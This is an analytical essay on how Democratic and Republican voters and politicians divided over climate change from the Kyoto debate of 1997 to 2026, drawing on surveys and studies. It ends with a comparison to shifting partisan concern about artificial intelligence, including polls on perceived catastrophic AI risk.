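The argument over Kyoto was the first long public dispute in which a Democratic administration promoted action on climate while prominent Republicans questioned whether it was needed. It began in earnest on 6 October 1997, when Clinton held a televised conference on climate change at the White House. *The impact of the fall 1997 debate about global warming* (Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser, 2000) reports two telephone surveys, one taken just before the conference and the other just after the Kyoto meeting. Interviewers called randomly chosen numbers and put the same questions to 688 adults between 17 September and 5 October 1997, and to a new sample of 725 between 20 December and 13 February 1998.

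The dispute reached a large audience. The researchers counted 12 national television stories about global warming from July to September and 224 from October to December. Newspaper stories rose from 214 to 519. Most of the autumn stories included someone saying global warming was real, and fewer than one in six included someone who doubted it. The share of people who said they had thought about the subject at least a moderate amount rose from 54 to 65 percent.

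National opinion hardly changed. Before the debate, 77 percent of people thought the world had probably been warming, and afterward 79 percent did. The share who wanted the federal government to do "a great deal" or "quite a bit" about warming went from 59 to 57 percent. In both surveys, about a third called it a very or extremely serious problem, far fewer than said so about crime. One of the few clear shifts was in the share willing to pay higher utility bills to reduce air pollution, which fell from 77 to 72 percent.

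People who called themselves strong Democrats or strong Republicans did move apart, and the gap widened on all four questions for which Krosnick and colleagues published figures:

| Question | Before: strong Democrats and strong Republicans | After: strong Democrats and strong Republicans | Change in party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world has probably been warming | 73% and 68% | 87% and 69% | 5 to 18 points |
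| It will warm in the future if nobody acts | 75% and 66% | 77% and 55% | 9 to 22 points |
| The government should limit air pollution by business | 88% and 84% | 94% and 80% | 4 to 14 points |
| Countries that receive US aid should have to cut air pollution | 74% and 67% | 84% and 70% | 7 to 14 points |

Which party's views shifted more depended on the question. Democrats became more convinced that warming had already occurred, while Republicans' views did not change. Republicans became much more doubtful about future warming, while Democrats' views barely changed. Both groups moved toward the administration's view on foreign aid, but Democrats moved faster.

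The second survey reached different people, so it can't show that any individual changed their mind. Each percentage also probably comes from only roughly 100 people, since about a third of Americans at the time called themselves strong partisans of one side or the other. A 13-point change in a gap could therefore be partly chance. The gap widened on all four questions, which makes chance less likely, though the same people answered all of them. Zaller's model also predicts this result when leaders begin to send opposing messages.

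The division had hardly begun among less committed voters. Guber reports that when Gallup asked in 1998 whether the effects of global warming had already started, 46 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans said yes. Either the autumn debate had moved only the strongest partisans, or its effect had faded. The two organizations also asked different questions, and it is easier to accept that temperatures have risen over a century than that the harm has begun.

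Researchers also disagree about who moved first. Guber notes that in the 1997 surveys partisan sorting was more likely among people who said they knew little about global warming, while a 2008 study by the sociologists Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright found more of it among people who claimed to understand the subject well. A possible explanation, though only a guess, is that people who had paid little attention before 1997 were first learning their party's position, and that a decade later those who followed the subject had heard the parties' positions most often.

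### Gallup polls from 1990 to 2010

In 1980, when the House gap was 17 points, two sociologists reviewed existing surveys and concluded that party was "not a crucial variable" in explaining public concern about the environment. Guber compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 in which people said how much they personally worried about six problems: global warming, air pollution, the loss of tropical rainforests, toxic waste in soil and water, pollution of drinking water, and pollution of rivers and lakes. In 1990 Democrats, Republicans and independents still gave almost the same answers on all six. By 2000 Republicans had begun to worry less than the others. By 2010 the gap had widened on all six problems and was widest on global warming.

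To measure the change, Guber gave each person 3 points for every problem that worried them "a great deal," 2 for "a fair amount," 1 for "only a little" and 0 for "not at all." Scores could range from 0 to 18. She then estimated how far a liberal Democrat's score would exceed a conservative Republican's if the two had the same age, education, income, race and sex. The difference was 1.03 points in 1990, 2.13 in 2000 and 4.46 in 2010.

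That comparison combines the effects of party and ideology, which Guber's model estimates separately. Being a Democrat rather than a Republican of the same ideology added about 0.7 points in 1990, 1.0 in 2000 and 1.9 in 2010. Being a liberal rather than a conservative in the same party added about 0.3, 1.1 and 2.5 points in those years. The effect of party more than doubled between 1990 and 2010, but the effect of ideology grew faster and became the larger of the two. Conservatives were also becoming more likely to be Republicans, and liberals to be Democrats, so the growing effects of party and ideology reinforced each other.

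Worry about the environment was so common in 1990 that half of respondents scored 15 or more, which left little room for a gap between the parties. A stricter question might still have shown only a small difference that year, since Democrats and Republicans agreed as late as 1998 about whether warming had begun.

By 2010 the division over climate was unusually large. That year Gallup asked people how much they worried about nearly a dozen national problems, including unemployment, health care and terrorism. Democrats and Republicans differed more over the quality of the environment than over anything else on the list, though illegal immigration came close. They differed even more over global warming, which was not on the list.

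### The gap year by year

Democrats and Republicans moved further apart on climate change between 2001 and 2010. McCright and Dunlap measured the gap using Gallup's annual March surveys of about 1,000 adults each. In 2001, 60 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans said that the effects of global warming had already begun, a gap of 11 points. The gap was 15 to 18 points in 2003 and 2004, 22 to 25 from 2005 to 2007, 33 in 2008 and 41 in 2010.

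At first, Democrats' views changed more than Republicans'. Between 2001 and 2008, the share of Democrats who said the effects of warming had begun rose by 15 points, to 76 percent, while the share of Republicans fell by 7. Over the next two years, the share fell by 6 points among Democrats and by 13 among Republicans, to 29 percent. Nationally, it fell from 54 percent in 2001 to 50 percent in 2010. McCright and Dunlap call this polarization, but they measured sorting, by ideology as well as by party. They found the same sorting on three other questions: whether human activity was the main cause, whether people worried a great deal about warming, and whether it would threaten their way of life.

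A reviewer of McCright and Dunlap's study asked whether the gap had grown because people were leaving the Republican Party, which lost supporters after 2003, rather than changing their minds. The researchers found that the remaining Republicans were slightly older, richer and more conservative than before. These differences seem too small to explain a 20-point fall in belief, and the analysis already took them into account. The researchers did not check whether Republicans who accepted climate science had been more likely to leave.

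Democrats with a college degree were much more likely than those without one to say that the effects of climate change had begun, while among Republicans the difference was small. Over the ten years, 59 percent of Democrats without a degree and 79 percent of those with one said so, compared with 40 and 45 percent of Republicans. The gap between the parties was therefore 19 points among people without degrees and 34 points among people with them.

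Among Democrats who said they understood global warming "very well," 79 percent said its effects had begun, compared with 62 percent of other Democrats. Among Republicans, the figures were 37 percent and 44 percent. Gallup did not test anyone's knowledge, so these answers measure confidence more than understanding. But the party gap was wider among educated people and among people who felt well informed, which is the opposite of what we would expect if ignorance had caused it.

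### What politicians were doing meanwhile

In Congress, a few Republicans kept supporting limits on emissions throughout the 2000s. As a candidate in 2000, George W. Bush promised to limit carbon dioxide from power stations, but in March 2001 he dropped the promise and rejected Kyoto. Senators John McCain, a Republican, and Joe Lieberman, a Democrat, then proposed a cap-and-trade system, in which the government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit. Their bill failed in October 2003 by 43 votes to 55, with six Republicans in favor, and a later version failed in 2005 by 38 to 60. When McCain ran for president in 2008, Dunlap and McCright suggested that a victory for him might narrow the gap between Republican and Democratic voters, according to Pacific Standard's *Climate Change Is Becoming a More Polarizing Topic*, but he lost to Obama. In June 2009 the House passed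 a Democratic cap-and-trade bill by 219 to 212, with eight Republicans in favor and 44 Democrats against, but the Senate never voted on it.

These votes make Congress look less divided over climate science than it was. In a 2007 poll of members by the magazine National Journal, which McCright and Dunlap cite, 95 percent of Democrats but only 13 percent of Republicans agreed that human activity had been proven beyond a reasonable doubt to be warming the Earth. Only 72 members answered, and they may not have been typical. The question also set a higher standard of proof than Gallup's did. Still, the gap between the parties was 82 points among these members, compared with 24 points among voters that year.

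### The gap in 2026

The gap among voters has continued to grow since 2010. In Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*, on its March 2026 poll, 82 percent of Democrats and 28 percent of Republicans said that the effects of global warming had begun. That gap of 54 points was up from 41 in 2010, and nearly all of the increase came from Democrats, since the Republican figure was 29 percent in 2010. Gallup interviewed 1,000 adults, according to UPI (2026), so each party's figure comes from only a few hundred people, and a change of a few points from one year to the next means little.

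The change since 2001 in opinion about the cause of warming resembles the invented survey of 200 voters. In 2001, majorities of both parties, 72 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans, blamed pollution from human activities more than natural changes. By 2026 the Democratic figure had risen to 90 percent and the Republican figure had fallen to 28 percent, which widened the gap from 20 to 62 points. The national figure rose only from 61 to 64 percent.

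The parties' voters are about as far apart on what the government should do. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports that 87 percent of Democrats and 31 percent of Republicans wanted the United States to do more about climate change, a gap of 56 points. The figures come from Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026), which is based on a March survey of 3,524 adults. In the decade Pew has asked the question, the gap has never been less than 51 points.

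### Who divided first

Politicians divided before voters, as Carmines and Stimson's theory would predict, but the delay was much shorter on climate than on the environment in general. Congress had a party gap on the environment by 1970, while voters still had almost none in 1990. On climate, Republican leaders in Congress began to attack the science after the 1994 election, strong partisans among the public had moved apart by the winter of 1997–98, and the wider public showed a party gap by 2001. The unanimous vote of July 1997 came in the middle of this change, so it was a poor guide to what followed.

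| Date | Politicians | Voters |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Gap of 17 points in House environmental scores (EHN) | Party hardly affects concern about the environment (Guber) |
| 1990 | Environmental scores already differ by party (Karol) | Almost no difference in worry about six environmental problems (Guber) |
| May 1993 | No House Republican votes for the budget with the energy tax; 38 Democrats oppose it | – |
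| 1995 | New Republican majority challenges climate science (McCright and Dunlap) | – |
| July 1997 | No gap on the Byrd–Hagel resolution, 95 to 0 | – |
| September–October 1997 | Clinton prepares to campaign for a treaty | Gap of 5 points between strong partisans on whether the world has warmed (Krosnick and colleagues) |
| December 1997–February 1998 | Clinton's negotiators have agreed to the Kyoto Protocol | Gap of 18 points on the same question (Krosnick and colleagues) |
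| 1998 | Clinton signs Kyoto but does not send it to the Senate | Gap of minus 1 point between all Democrats and Republicans on whether the effects have begun (Guber) |
| 2001 | George W. Bush rejects Kyoto | Gap of 11 points on whether the effects have begun (McCright and Dunlap) |
| 2007 | Gap of 82 points among 72 members of Congress on whether human-caused warming is proven (McCright and Dunlap) | Gap of 24 points on whether the effects have begun (McCright and Dunlap) |
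| 2010 | Senate leaders give up on a cap-and-trade bill | Gap of 41 points (McCright and Dunlap) |
| 2016 | Gaps of 89 points in House environmental scores and 82 in Senate scores (Inside Climate News) | – |
| 2026 | – | Gap of 54 points on whether the effects have begun (Gallup) |

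## What drove the parties apart on climate?

Party and ideology are now two of the personal characteristics that best predict who doubts climate change, according to a meta-analysis cited in *Can the partisan divide in climate change attitudes be bridged?* (Rode and Ditto, 2021). In 1990, a person's party barely predicted how much they worried about global warming.

Researchers have offered four main explanations for the partisan split on climate. One is that companies and conservative think tanks campaigned against climate policy. Another is that voters copied their own party's leaders or recoiled from the other party's. A third is that Republicans disliked the proposed remedies and came to doubt the problem. The last is that opinion on most issues was dividing along party lines, and climate was one of them. Each explanation implies a different order of events, so the dates of those events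 help in judging them.

### Industry and the think tanks

In 1989 companies and trade associations from the oil, coal, car and manufacturing industries formed the Global Climate Coalition. The coalition could endorse the 1992 climate treaty because it contained no binding limits, but it fought the Kyoto Protocol, which did contain them. In public it stressed doubts about the science, although its technical advisers had written in a 1995 draft that the basic science of the greenhouse effect was well established. Several large members, including BP and Ford, left in the late 1990s, and the coalition disbanded soon after George W. Bush rejected Kyoto in 2001. In briefing notes from that year, the State Department attributed his decision partly to the coalition's advice.

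Conservative think tanks made a similar case. In *Challenging Global Warming as a Social Problem*, McCright and Dunlap (2000) tried to measure how much these think tanks published. They listed 30 influential think tanks and searched the websites of the 26 that had one. On 14 of the sites they found 278 documents about global warming from 1990 to 1997, and they analyzed the 224 that they could print out or buy cheaply.

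The sample contains no documents from 1990 and only a few from each year until 1996, which had more than all the earlier years combined. Another 166, about three quarters of the total, dated from 1997, the year of the Kyoto Protocol. Books and long policy studies also gave way to press releases, which averaged less than a page, and newspaper opinion pieces. The think tanks, which had at first written mostly for policymakers, were now also writing for the public.

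The documents made three main claims: that the evidence for global warming was weak or wrong, that warming would do more good than harm if it happened, and that the proposed remedies would do more harm than good. The first two claims are about climate, but the third is about policy, and someone could believe it while accepting everything the climate scientists said.

The think tanks also found scientists to make the argument. In *Defeating Kyoto*, McCright and Dunlap (2003) studied five prominent skeptics: Sallie Baliunas, Robert Balling, Richard Lindzen, Patrick Michaels and Fred Singer. All but Balling were fellows of at least one conservative think tank. In 1997 the National Center for Policy Analysis held a press conference with Balling for members of the House and another with Baliunas for senators. Citizens for a Sound Economy Foundation produced radio advertisements that mocked environmentalists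 for predicting an apocalypse. On 1 December, as the Kyoto talks opened, the Competitive Enterprise Institute released a radio advertisement that reminded listeners of the energy crises of the 1970s.

Congress also heard from the think tanks directly. Between 1990 and 1997, witnesses gave 287 testimonies at 37 hearings mainly about global warming. Think-tank fellows gave nine of these, three in the five years up to 1994 and six in the three years after Republicans won control. Their yearly rate more than tripled, though the numbers are tiny. The five skeptics also became more visible in hearings and large newspapers after 1994, according to McCright and Dunlap.

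The yearly counts of documents probably exaggerate how suddenly the campaign grew. The researchers finished searching the websites in April 1998, and few organizations had a website before the mid-1990s. A think tank also had more reason to post a recent press release than a report from 1991. The search found nothing from before 1990 on any of the websites, so it missed at least one important early document, the Marshall Institute's first report disputing climate science, which Antonio and Brulle's *The Unbearable Lightness of Politics* dates to 1989.

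### Did the think tanks lead Republican politicians?

The Marshall Institute's 1989 report is the best evidence that its scientists drove the parties apart on climate. They briefed officials in George H. W. Bush's White House on it, and John Sununu, the chief of staff, who ran his own climate models, welcomed support from people with scientific credentials. But even without the report, he would likely have distrusted a policy that threatened to limit the use of coal and oil.

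Politicians were also voicing doubts in public before most of the think-tank documents appeared. Early studies of news coverage, which McCright and Dunlap review, found that reporters covering global warming relied mainly on scientists at first but soon turned to economic and political sources. Many of the researchers linked the growing skepticism in the news around 1990 to these new political sources, especially members of the Bush administration.

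The increase in testimony after 1994 also suggests that the think tanks were partly following Republican politicians. The majority party on a congressional committee chooses most of the witnesses. Think-tank fellows testified more often because Republican chairmen now invited them, and the chairmen must already have had some idea of what they wanted to hear. McCright and Dunlap likewise argue that the Republican victory gave the think tanks an opening.

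In July 1997, the Competitive Enterprise Institute put Michaels in front of reporters at the National Press Club. Ten days later, the Senate voted unanimously for the Byrd-Hagel resolution. The vote is weaker evidence of the institute's influence than it looks, because the resolution did not dispute climate science and Democrats had their own reasons to vote for it.

Politicians and think tanks most likely made each other more effective. Republicans from coal, oil and manufacturing states already had economic reasons to oppose binding limits, as the Senate debate of 1992 showed. Think tanks gave them experts and arguments, including a 1996 briefing book for congressional candidates with two pages on global warming. They also made it easier for politicians to go from saying a policy cost too much to saying there was no problem to solve.

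### Did the campaign reach voters?

The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula doubt that climate denial reached many people directly. Their Breakthrough Institute essay, *How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization*, draws on their studies of news coverage. Between 1984 and 2014, people or groups who denied climate science appeared in no more than 25 percent of news articles on climate. Industry groups appeared more often over time, but only 16 percent of their messages denied the science, mostly around the Kyoto talks. Language stressing scientific uncertainty appeared in nearly 45 percent of coverage in 1997 and about 10 percent in 2014.

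These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that the campaign alone divided voters. Skeptics and talk of uncertainty became less common in the news while the party gap among voters widened. If voters had been learning to doubt climate science directly from skeptics in the news, the gap should have grown fastest in the late 1990s.

Conflicting experts can confuse the public without dividing it by party. Genetically modified food is an example. Merkley and Stecula found that among articles on the subject that featured an expert, about 40 percent included one who challenged the scientific consensus, compared with 17 percent for climate. Yet when Pew Research Center asked in 2016 whether genetically modified foods were worse for people's health, 39 percent of Republicans and 40 percent of Democrats said yes.

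Counting appearances doesn't measure how persuasive anyone was, though. The Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*, which introduces the environmental writer George Marshall's reply to the essay, includes the argument that a confident performer with a good story will beat a nervous scientist who adds a caveat to every sentence. Merkley and Stecula accept that Fox News, which many Republicans watched, disputed the science far more often than other outlets. They also allow that the campaign may have been an important influence on Republican officeholders. If so, it could have reached voters through the politicians they trusted.

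### Voters and the other side's leaders

In Zaller's model, attentive people resist messages from the other side. A Republican who hears a Democrat warn about global warming is unlikely to be persuaded, but she doesn't become more skeptical either. Merkley and Stecula argue that Democratic warnings, which they call "out-party" cues, actually made Republicans more skeptical.

Merkley and Stecula (2020) tested the idea in *Party Cues in the News*. They combined nearly 200 polls into an index of climate skepticism, by year from 1986 to 2014 and by quarter from 2001 to 2014. Then they used software to search news coverage for signals from each party's politicians, and checked whether changes in those signals came before or after changes in skepticism.

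Democrats dominated the coverage. From 2006, when climate became a major news story, reporters mentioned Democratic politicians more and more, at times in over half of climate stories. Mentions of Republicans had been falling since 2001 and eventually dropped below 10 percent. Democrats also sent a much clearer message. Since the 1990s, between 90 and 100 percent of their messages had supported either climate science or action to limit warming. Under George W. Bush, fewer than 20 percent of Republican messages cast doubt on the science. In Obama's second term, over 40 percent rejected either the science or policies to limit warming.

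Republican skepticism tended to rise after Democratic messages increased, as one would expect from a backlash. Merkley and Stecula's main example is Al Gore, whom three quarters of Republicans disliked. In 2007, the year after his documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* came out, he featured in nearly a quarter of network television reports on climate and more than half of Fox News's.

A third factor, such as a climate bill in Congress, could still have caused both changes by giving Democrats more to talk about and Republicans more to dislike. So Merkley and Stecula also ran an experiment on 3,000 Americans, recruited through a website where people do small tasks for pay. Republicans who read that Democratic politicians endorsed climate science reported more skeptical views.

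The experiment makes a backlash plausible, but the Gallup surveys suggest that it can explain only part of the gap. Until 2008 the gap grew mainly because Democrats became more convinced, presumably because they trusted people like Gore. Over the whole period from 2001 to 2026, Republicans account for about half of the growth. A backlash might have had a larger effect than these figures suggest, because growing scientific evidence might otherwise have made Republicans more worried. But messages from voters' own leaders are needed to explain the half that came from Democrats.

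The study is also much better evidence about why the gap widened than about why it opened, because its quarterly figures begin in 2001, when the parties' voters had already started to divide. For earlier years it has only one figure a year, which is too few to show whether Democratic messages or Republican doubts came first in the months around Kyoto.

Republican leaders may also have been less ambiguous than news coverage made them look. Guber notes that by 2002 consultants were coaching Republican candidates on how to oppose climate policy without offending voters. In a memo, one consultant, Frank Luntz, advised them to stress that the science was uncertain. A party following such advice would produce few outright denials for a computer to count. By 2015 the party's position was much less ambiguous. That year Senator James Inhofe of Oklahoma, the chairman of the Senate's environment committee,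 threw a snowball in the chamber to dispute global warming. Guber cites a count of 182 members of that Congress who had denied global warming or questioned whether humans caused it, all of them Republicans.

### Other tests of the cue explanation

A 2017 study by the sociologists Robert Brulle and Jason Carmichael covered 2001 to 2013. It used path analysis, a statistical method that estimates how one thing affects another through steps in between. The study found that signals from politicians influenced how much attention the news media gave to climate change, and that more coverage raised public concern.

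Politicians play a leading role in both studies. But Carmichael and Brulle were explaining average concern nationwide, which can rise or fall without changing the party gap. In a companion study with Julia Huxster, they analyzed Democrats and Republicans separately. Major scientific reports raised concern among Democrats and had no effect on Republicans. When liberal media covered climate change more, Republicans became less concerned. This supports the idea of a backlash, although Republicans were reacting to news outlets rather than to named politicians.

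Cues from politicians influenced conservatives' views on climate change but not their views on evolution, though scientists agree about both. *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler 2017) found that following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of climate skepticism among conservatives, but had no influence on whether they rejected evolution. This is probably because religious conservatives learn about evolution in church and at home, long before they hear a politician mention it, while hardly anyone had a view of the greenhouse effect before politicians started arguing about it.

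Skytte (2025) found in *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues* that the party cues in real news reports barely change most people's views on policy. Many earlier experiments gave people a short text that made the parties' positions obvious, while an ordinary article mixes them with other details. A decade of such articles might still change people's views a good deal, but an experiment that lasts a few minutes can't show that.

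The recession that began in late 2007 also makes the effect of party cues harder to isolate. In Pew surveys that Antonio and Brulle cite, the share of people who saw solid evidence of warming fell in every group between April 2008 and October 2009. The steepest drop was 28 points, among moderate and liberal Republicans, and the share fell by 22 points among independents. If party cues had been the main cause, the drop should have been largest among conservative Republicans and much smaller among independents. Antonio and Brulle think that worry about jobs and energy prices hardened opposition to climate policy and weakened support for it. Those worries may explain part of the 13-point fall among Republicans in Gallup's surveys over roughly the same two years, just as a Democratic president was promoting a climate bill.

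### Disliking the remedy, doubting the problem

People sometimes doubt that a problem is real because they dislike the proposed remedy. The psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay named this "solution aversion" in a 2014 paper. They argued that many Republicans accepted that the government would have to regulate the economy more heavily if climate science was right, and looked for faults in the evidence because they objected to that regulation rather than to the science itself.

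In one experiment, Republicans and Democrats all read the same statement that temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees Fahrenheit during the 21st century. Some then read about a remedy that relied on regulation, such as a tax on carbon emissions, while others read about one that relied on the free market, such as new green technology.

Among Republicans who read about regulation as a remedy, 22 percent said that temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement claimed, compared with 55 percent of those who read about a free-market remedy. The remedy made no difference to the answers of Democrats, who had less reason to object to either.

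Liberals reacted the same way when they disliked the remedy. Another experiment proposed either stricter or looser gun laws as the remedy for violent home break-ins. People who favored gun control thought such break-ins were less common when the proposed remedy was looser laws.

The 33-point difference among Republicans is large but imprecise, because the experiments each had only 120 to 188 people. If each group had 30 Republicans, for example, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 56 points. The experiment also measured what people said a few minutes after reading about a policy, and nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

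Solution aversion fits the behavior of politicians well. Leaders of both parties called the greenhouse effect serious when nobody had to vote for a costly limit on carbon dioxide. Republican leaders began to attack the science between the energy tax of 1993 and the Kyoto treaty of 1997, as the costs were becoming real. McCright and Dunlap similarly describe the think tanks' campaign as a response to the threat of a binding treaty, which conservatives believed would damage the free market and national sovereignty.

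It also fits a result from the autumn of 1997, when strong Republicans became more doubtful about future warming but not about past warming. One guess is that people can accept past warming without committing to a policy, but a prediction of what will happen "if nobody acts" is close to an argument for acting.

The timing fits ordinary voters less well. In 1998, after the energy tax and Kyoto, Democrats and Republicans as a whole were still equally likely to say that the effects of warming had begun. Most people probably had not heard enough about the remedies to dislike them. They could learn that climate policy meant regulation and higher energy prices only from politicians, activists and the news.

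Cost alone does not explain why doubt took hold in just one party, either. Democrats helped to kill the energy tax, and dozens of them voted against the cap-and-trade bill of 2009. Many of them represented coal miners, oil workers or factory workers, and had as much reason as any Republican to fear climate policies. Democrats who opposed a climate bill usually said it would hurt their districts. Their party's leaders accepted the science, and denying it would have annoyed many of the party's voters and donors.

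### Would climate have divided the parties anyway?

From the 1970s onward, the parties moved apart on many issues. Antonio and Brulle see the argument over climate as part of a larger conflict about how much the government should interfere in markets. In their account, business leaders and conservatives began building a network of think tanks in the 1970s to promote deregulation and lower taxes, and environmental rules were an early target. Reagan then put opponents of regulation in charge of the agencies that enforced those rules. Climate change entered this conflict late, but it alarmed believers in free markets because almost every business and household burns fossil fuel.

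The best explanation for why Republicans rather than Democrats became the doubters is that the parties in Congress had already split over both the environment and regulation before climate change became an issue. Climate change was an environmental problem whose remedy was regulation, so politicians and activists could fit it into arguments they had been having for years.

But a general trend should have widened the party gap on climate about as much as on other issues, and the climate gap grew more. Pew Research Center has tracked ten questions about political values, such as whether the government should do more for the needy and whether immigrants strengthen the country. The average party gap on these questions rose 21 points, from 15 in 1994 to 36 in 2017. In Gallup surveys that Merkley and Stecula cite, the party gap in the share of people who worried a great deal about climate change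 rose 35 points in less time, from 14 in 2000 to 49 in 2017. The questions are too different for an exact comparison, but Gallup's 2010 survey of national worries pointed to the same conclusion.

Guber's analysis of party and ideology provides a second test. The difference between liberals and conservatives within the same party grew, and so did the difference between Democrats and Republicans with the same ideology, so people's views of environmental problems had become more closely tied to their politics. If conservatives had simply moved into the Republican Party and liberals into the Democratic Party, without anyone changing their mind about the environment, the gap between the parties would have grown but those two differences would have stayed the same.

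The general trend toward polarization also started too early to explain the climate gap on its own. The parties were already 15 points apart on Pew's ten questions in 1994, but as late as 1998 Gallup found no gap on whether the effects of warming had begun. Voters must have learned from some more specific event that the parties now disagreed on climate, and the fight over Kyoto is the obvious candidate.

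Wider sorting probably strengthened that signal. Merkley and Stecula report that politicians appeared in about a third of all news stories in the late 1970s and in two thirds by 2016. The average voter in the 2000s therefore had many more chances to learn where the parties stood on any issue, including climate. Republican politicians also had fewer liberal voters to lose. Inhofe had cosponsored the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990 as a member of the House, and McConnell had voted for them in the Senate. Both stayed in Congress and became leading opponents of climate policy, so at least part of the change came from politicians adapting to their party rather than from new ones replacing them.

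### How the explanations fit together

The prospect of costly limits on emissions seems to have started the split between the parties. It gave industry and conservative think tanks a reason to organize, and Republican politicians a reason to listen to them. Industry and the think tanks had begun organizing by 1990, when governments were starting to discuss targets, and they did much more once a binding treaty was likely. Republicans were the party that objected because of the older conflict over regulation.

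Ordinary voters divided later, mostly by following cues from their parties. The strongest partisans moved apart during the public argument over the Kyoto Protocol. The rest followed over the next decade, as Democratic politicians spoke about climate more often and Republican politicians resisted climate bills. By then, skeptics from the think tanks were appearing in the news less often, but Republican politicians and commentators could still use their arguments.

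The least certain part of this account is how much the organized campaign mattered. Republican senators were already objecting to the cost of carbon limits in 1992, when the think tanks had published little, and they would probably have opposed Kyoto without the campaign. They could have done so while accepting the science, as many Democrats from coal states did. The campaign's biggest effect may have been to give them a second argument, doubt about the science, which their voters could adopt as a belief about the climate itself.

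Republicans' dislike of Democratic messengers is also hard to separate from their dislike of what those messengers proposed. Experiments can vary one at a time, as Merkley and Stecula did with the messenger and Campbell and Kay did with the remedy. But a Republican watching the news in 2007 usually encountered both together, because the politician warning about global warming was a Democrat who wanted the government to limit emissions.

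## How evenly is worry about AI spread among Republican and Democratic voters?

Until 2025, Republicans worried more about artificial intelligence than Democrats did. The clearest record comes from Pew Research Center (2026), which has asked American adults every year since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. The table shows the percentage who said they were more concerned, with independents who lean toward a party counted as members of it.

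| Year | All adults | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 45 | −14 |
| 2022 | 38 | 31 | 45 | −14 |
| 2023 | 52 | 46 | 59 | −13 |
| 2024 | 51 | 46 | 55 | −9 |
| 2025 | 50 | 51 | 50 | +1 |
| 2026 | 52 | 56 | 49 | +7 |

Between 2022 and 2023, as chatbots such as ChatGPT came into wide use, concern rose by 15 points among Democrats and 14 among Republicans, so the gap between the parties hardly changed. After 2023, concern rose by another 10 points among Democrats but fell by 10 among Republicans. The national figure was 52 percent in both 2023 and 2026, so it does not show this split.

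Republicans and Democrats were about equally worried about AI in 2025. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, reported that 51 percent of Democrats and 50 percent of Republicans in Pew's June survey of 5,023 adults were more concerned than excited. They also noted that Democratic concern had been rising while Republican concern fell. A year later, Democrats had overtaken Republicans, with the share who were more concerned than excited 7 points higher among Democrats.

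Chance can easily produce a 3-point gap in samples of about 5,000 people, so the parties were level in 2025 but probably not in 2026. The 7-point gap in 2026 is still only half the gap in 2021, when Republicans were the more worried party. By this measure, party predicts worry about AI less well than it did five years ago. The gap is worth watching because it has moved in the same direction every year since 2022.

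Concern about AI changed mostly among liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans. It rose from 45 percent in 2023 to 63 percent in 2026 among liberal Democrats, and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans. Pew found no significant change among the rest of either party. In 2023 liberal Democrats were no more concerned than Democrats as a whole, so ideology began to matter within the party only after that. Strong partisans were also the first to divide over global warming in 1997. Zaller's model would predict something similar, since people with strong political commitments tend to hear their leaders first. But Pew grouped people by ideology, which is only a rough substitute for how closely they follow the news.

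The two parties also moved at different times. Nine points of the 10-point fall in Republican concern had happened by June 2025. Democratic concern did not change between 2023 and 2024, then rose by 5 points in each of the next two years. Donald Trump's return to the White House in January 2025 could explain the timing of the Democratic rise. It cannot explain the drop in Republican concern from 59 to 55 percent while Joe Biden was still president, though a drop that small may be partly chance. As with the climate polls, some of the movement could also come from people switching parties without changing their views on AI.

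In another survey, the parties' positions reversed even more sharply. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that in late 2024, 56 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, 44 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans did. The national figure again barely changed.

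### Two studies of AI and political division

Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and three colleagues asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians how they expected AI to affect prices, product quality and jobs (described in Dolan, *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, July 2026). Their preprint, *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, concludes that these beliefs were already "polarizing voters along existing partisan lines."

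*Mapping the Mindsets* (2026), Magistro's account of the project, dates the survey to November 2023. At that time, Republicans were 13 points more likely than Democrats to tell Pew that AI concerned them. The study is therefore evidence that beliefs about AI could line up with party early on, but the alignment today is probably different from the one it found, and may be close to the reverse.

The researchers sorted people into four types. "Complementers" expect AI to help workers, "substituters" expect it to replace them, and the other two types are skeptical or unsure. Substituters were more likely to support heavy regulation of AI, taxes on automation and limits on immigration. Republicans usually campaign on limiting immigration, and Democrats are generally more comfortable with such regulation and taxes, so a politician from either party could have appealed to substituters.

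Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) started from the premise that AI had not become a strongly polarizing issue in advanced democracies, and tried to explain why. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found that most knew little about AI, expected it to hurt workers and wanted the government to act. Their paper is dated March 2026, three months before the Pew survey that first found Democrats clearly more worried than Republicans.

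### Worry about catastrophe

Pew's question doesn't specify the source of concern, so someone who fears for her job and someone who fears a machine takeover can both choose "more concerned than excited." To measure concern about AI risk, pollsters have to ask about it directly.

Public First, a research firm in London, surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026. At the time, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, was calling for slower development. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the results by how people voted in the 2024 presidential election. On both the left and the right, 17 percent of voters thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Another 26 percent on the left and 17 percent on the right saw a significant risk, while 29 percent on the left and 27 percent on the right saw a moderate one. In total, 72 percent of voters on the left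 and 61 percent on the right saw at least a moderate risk, a gap of 11 points.

An earlier poll by academic researchers found a similar gap, with 60 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans believing that AI would threaten the future of humanity (Cobb County Courier, *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*).

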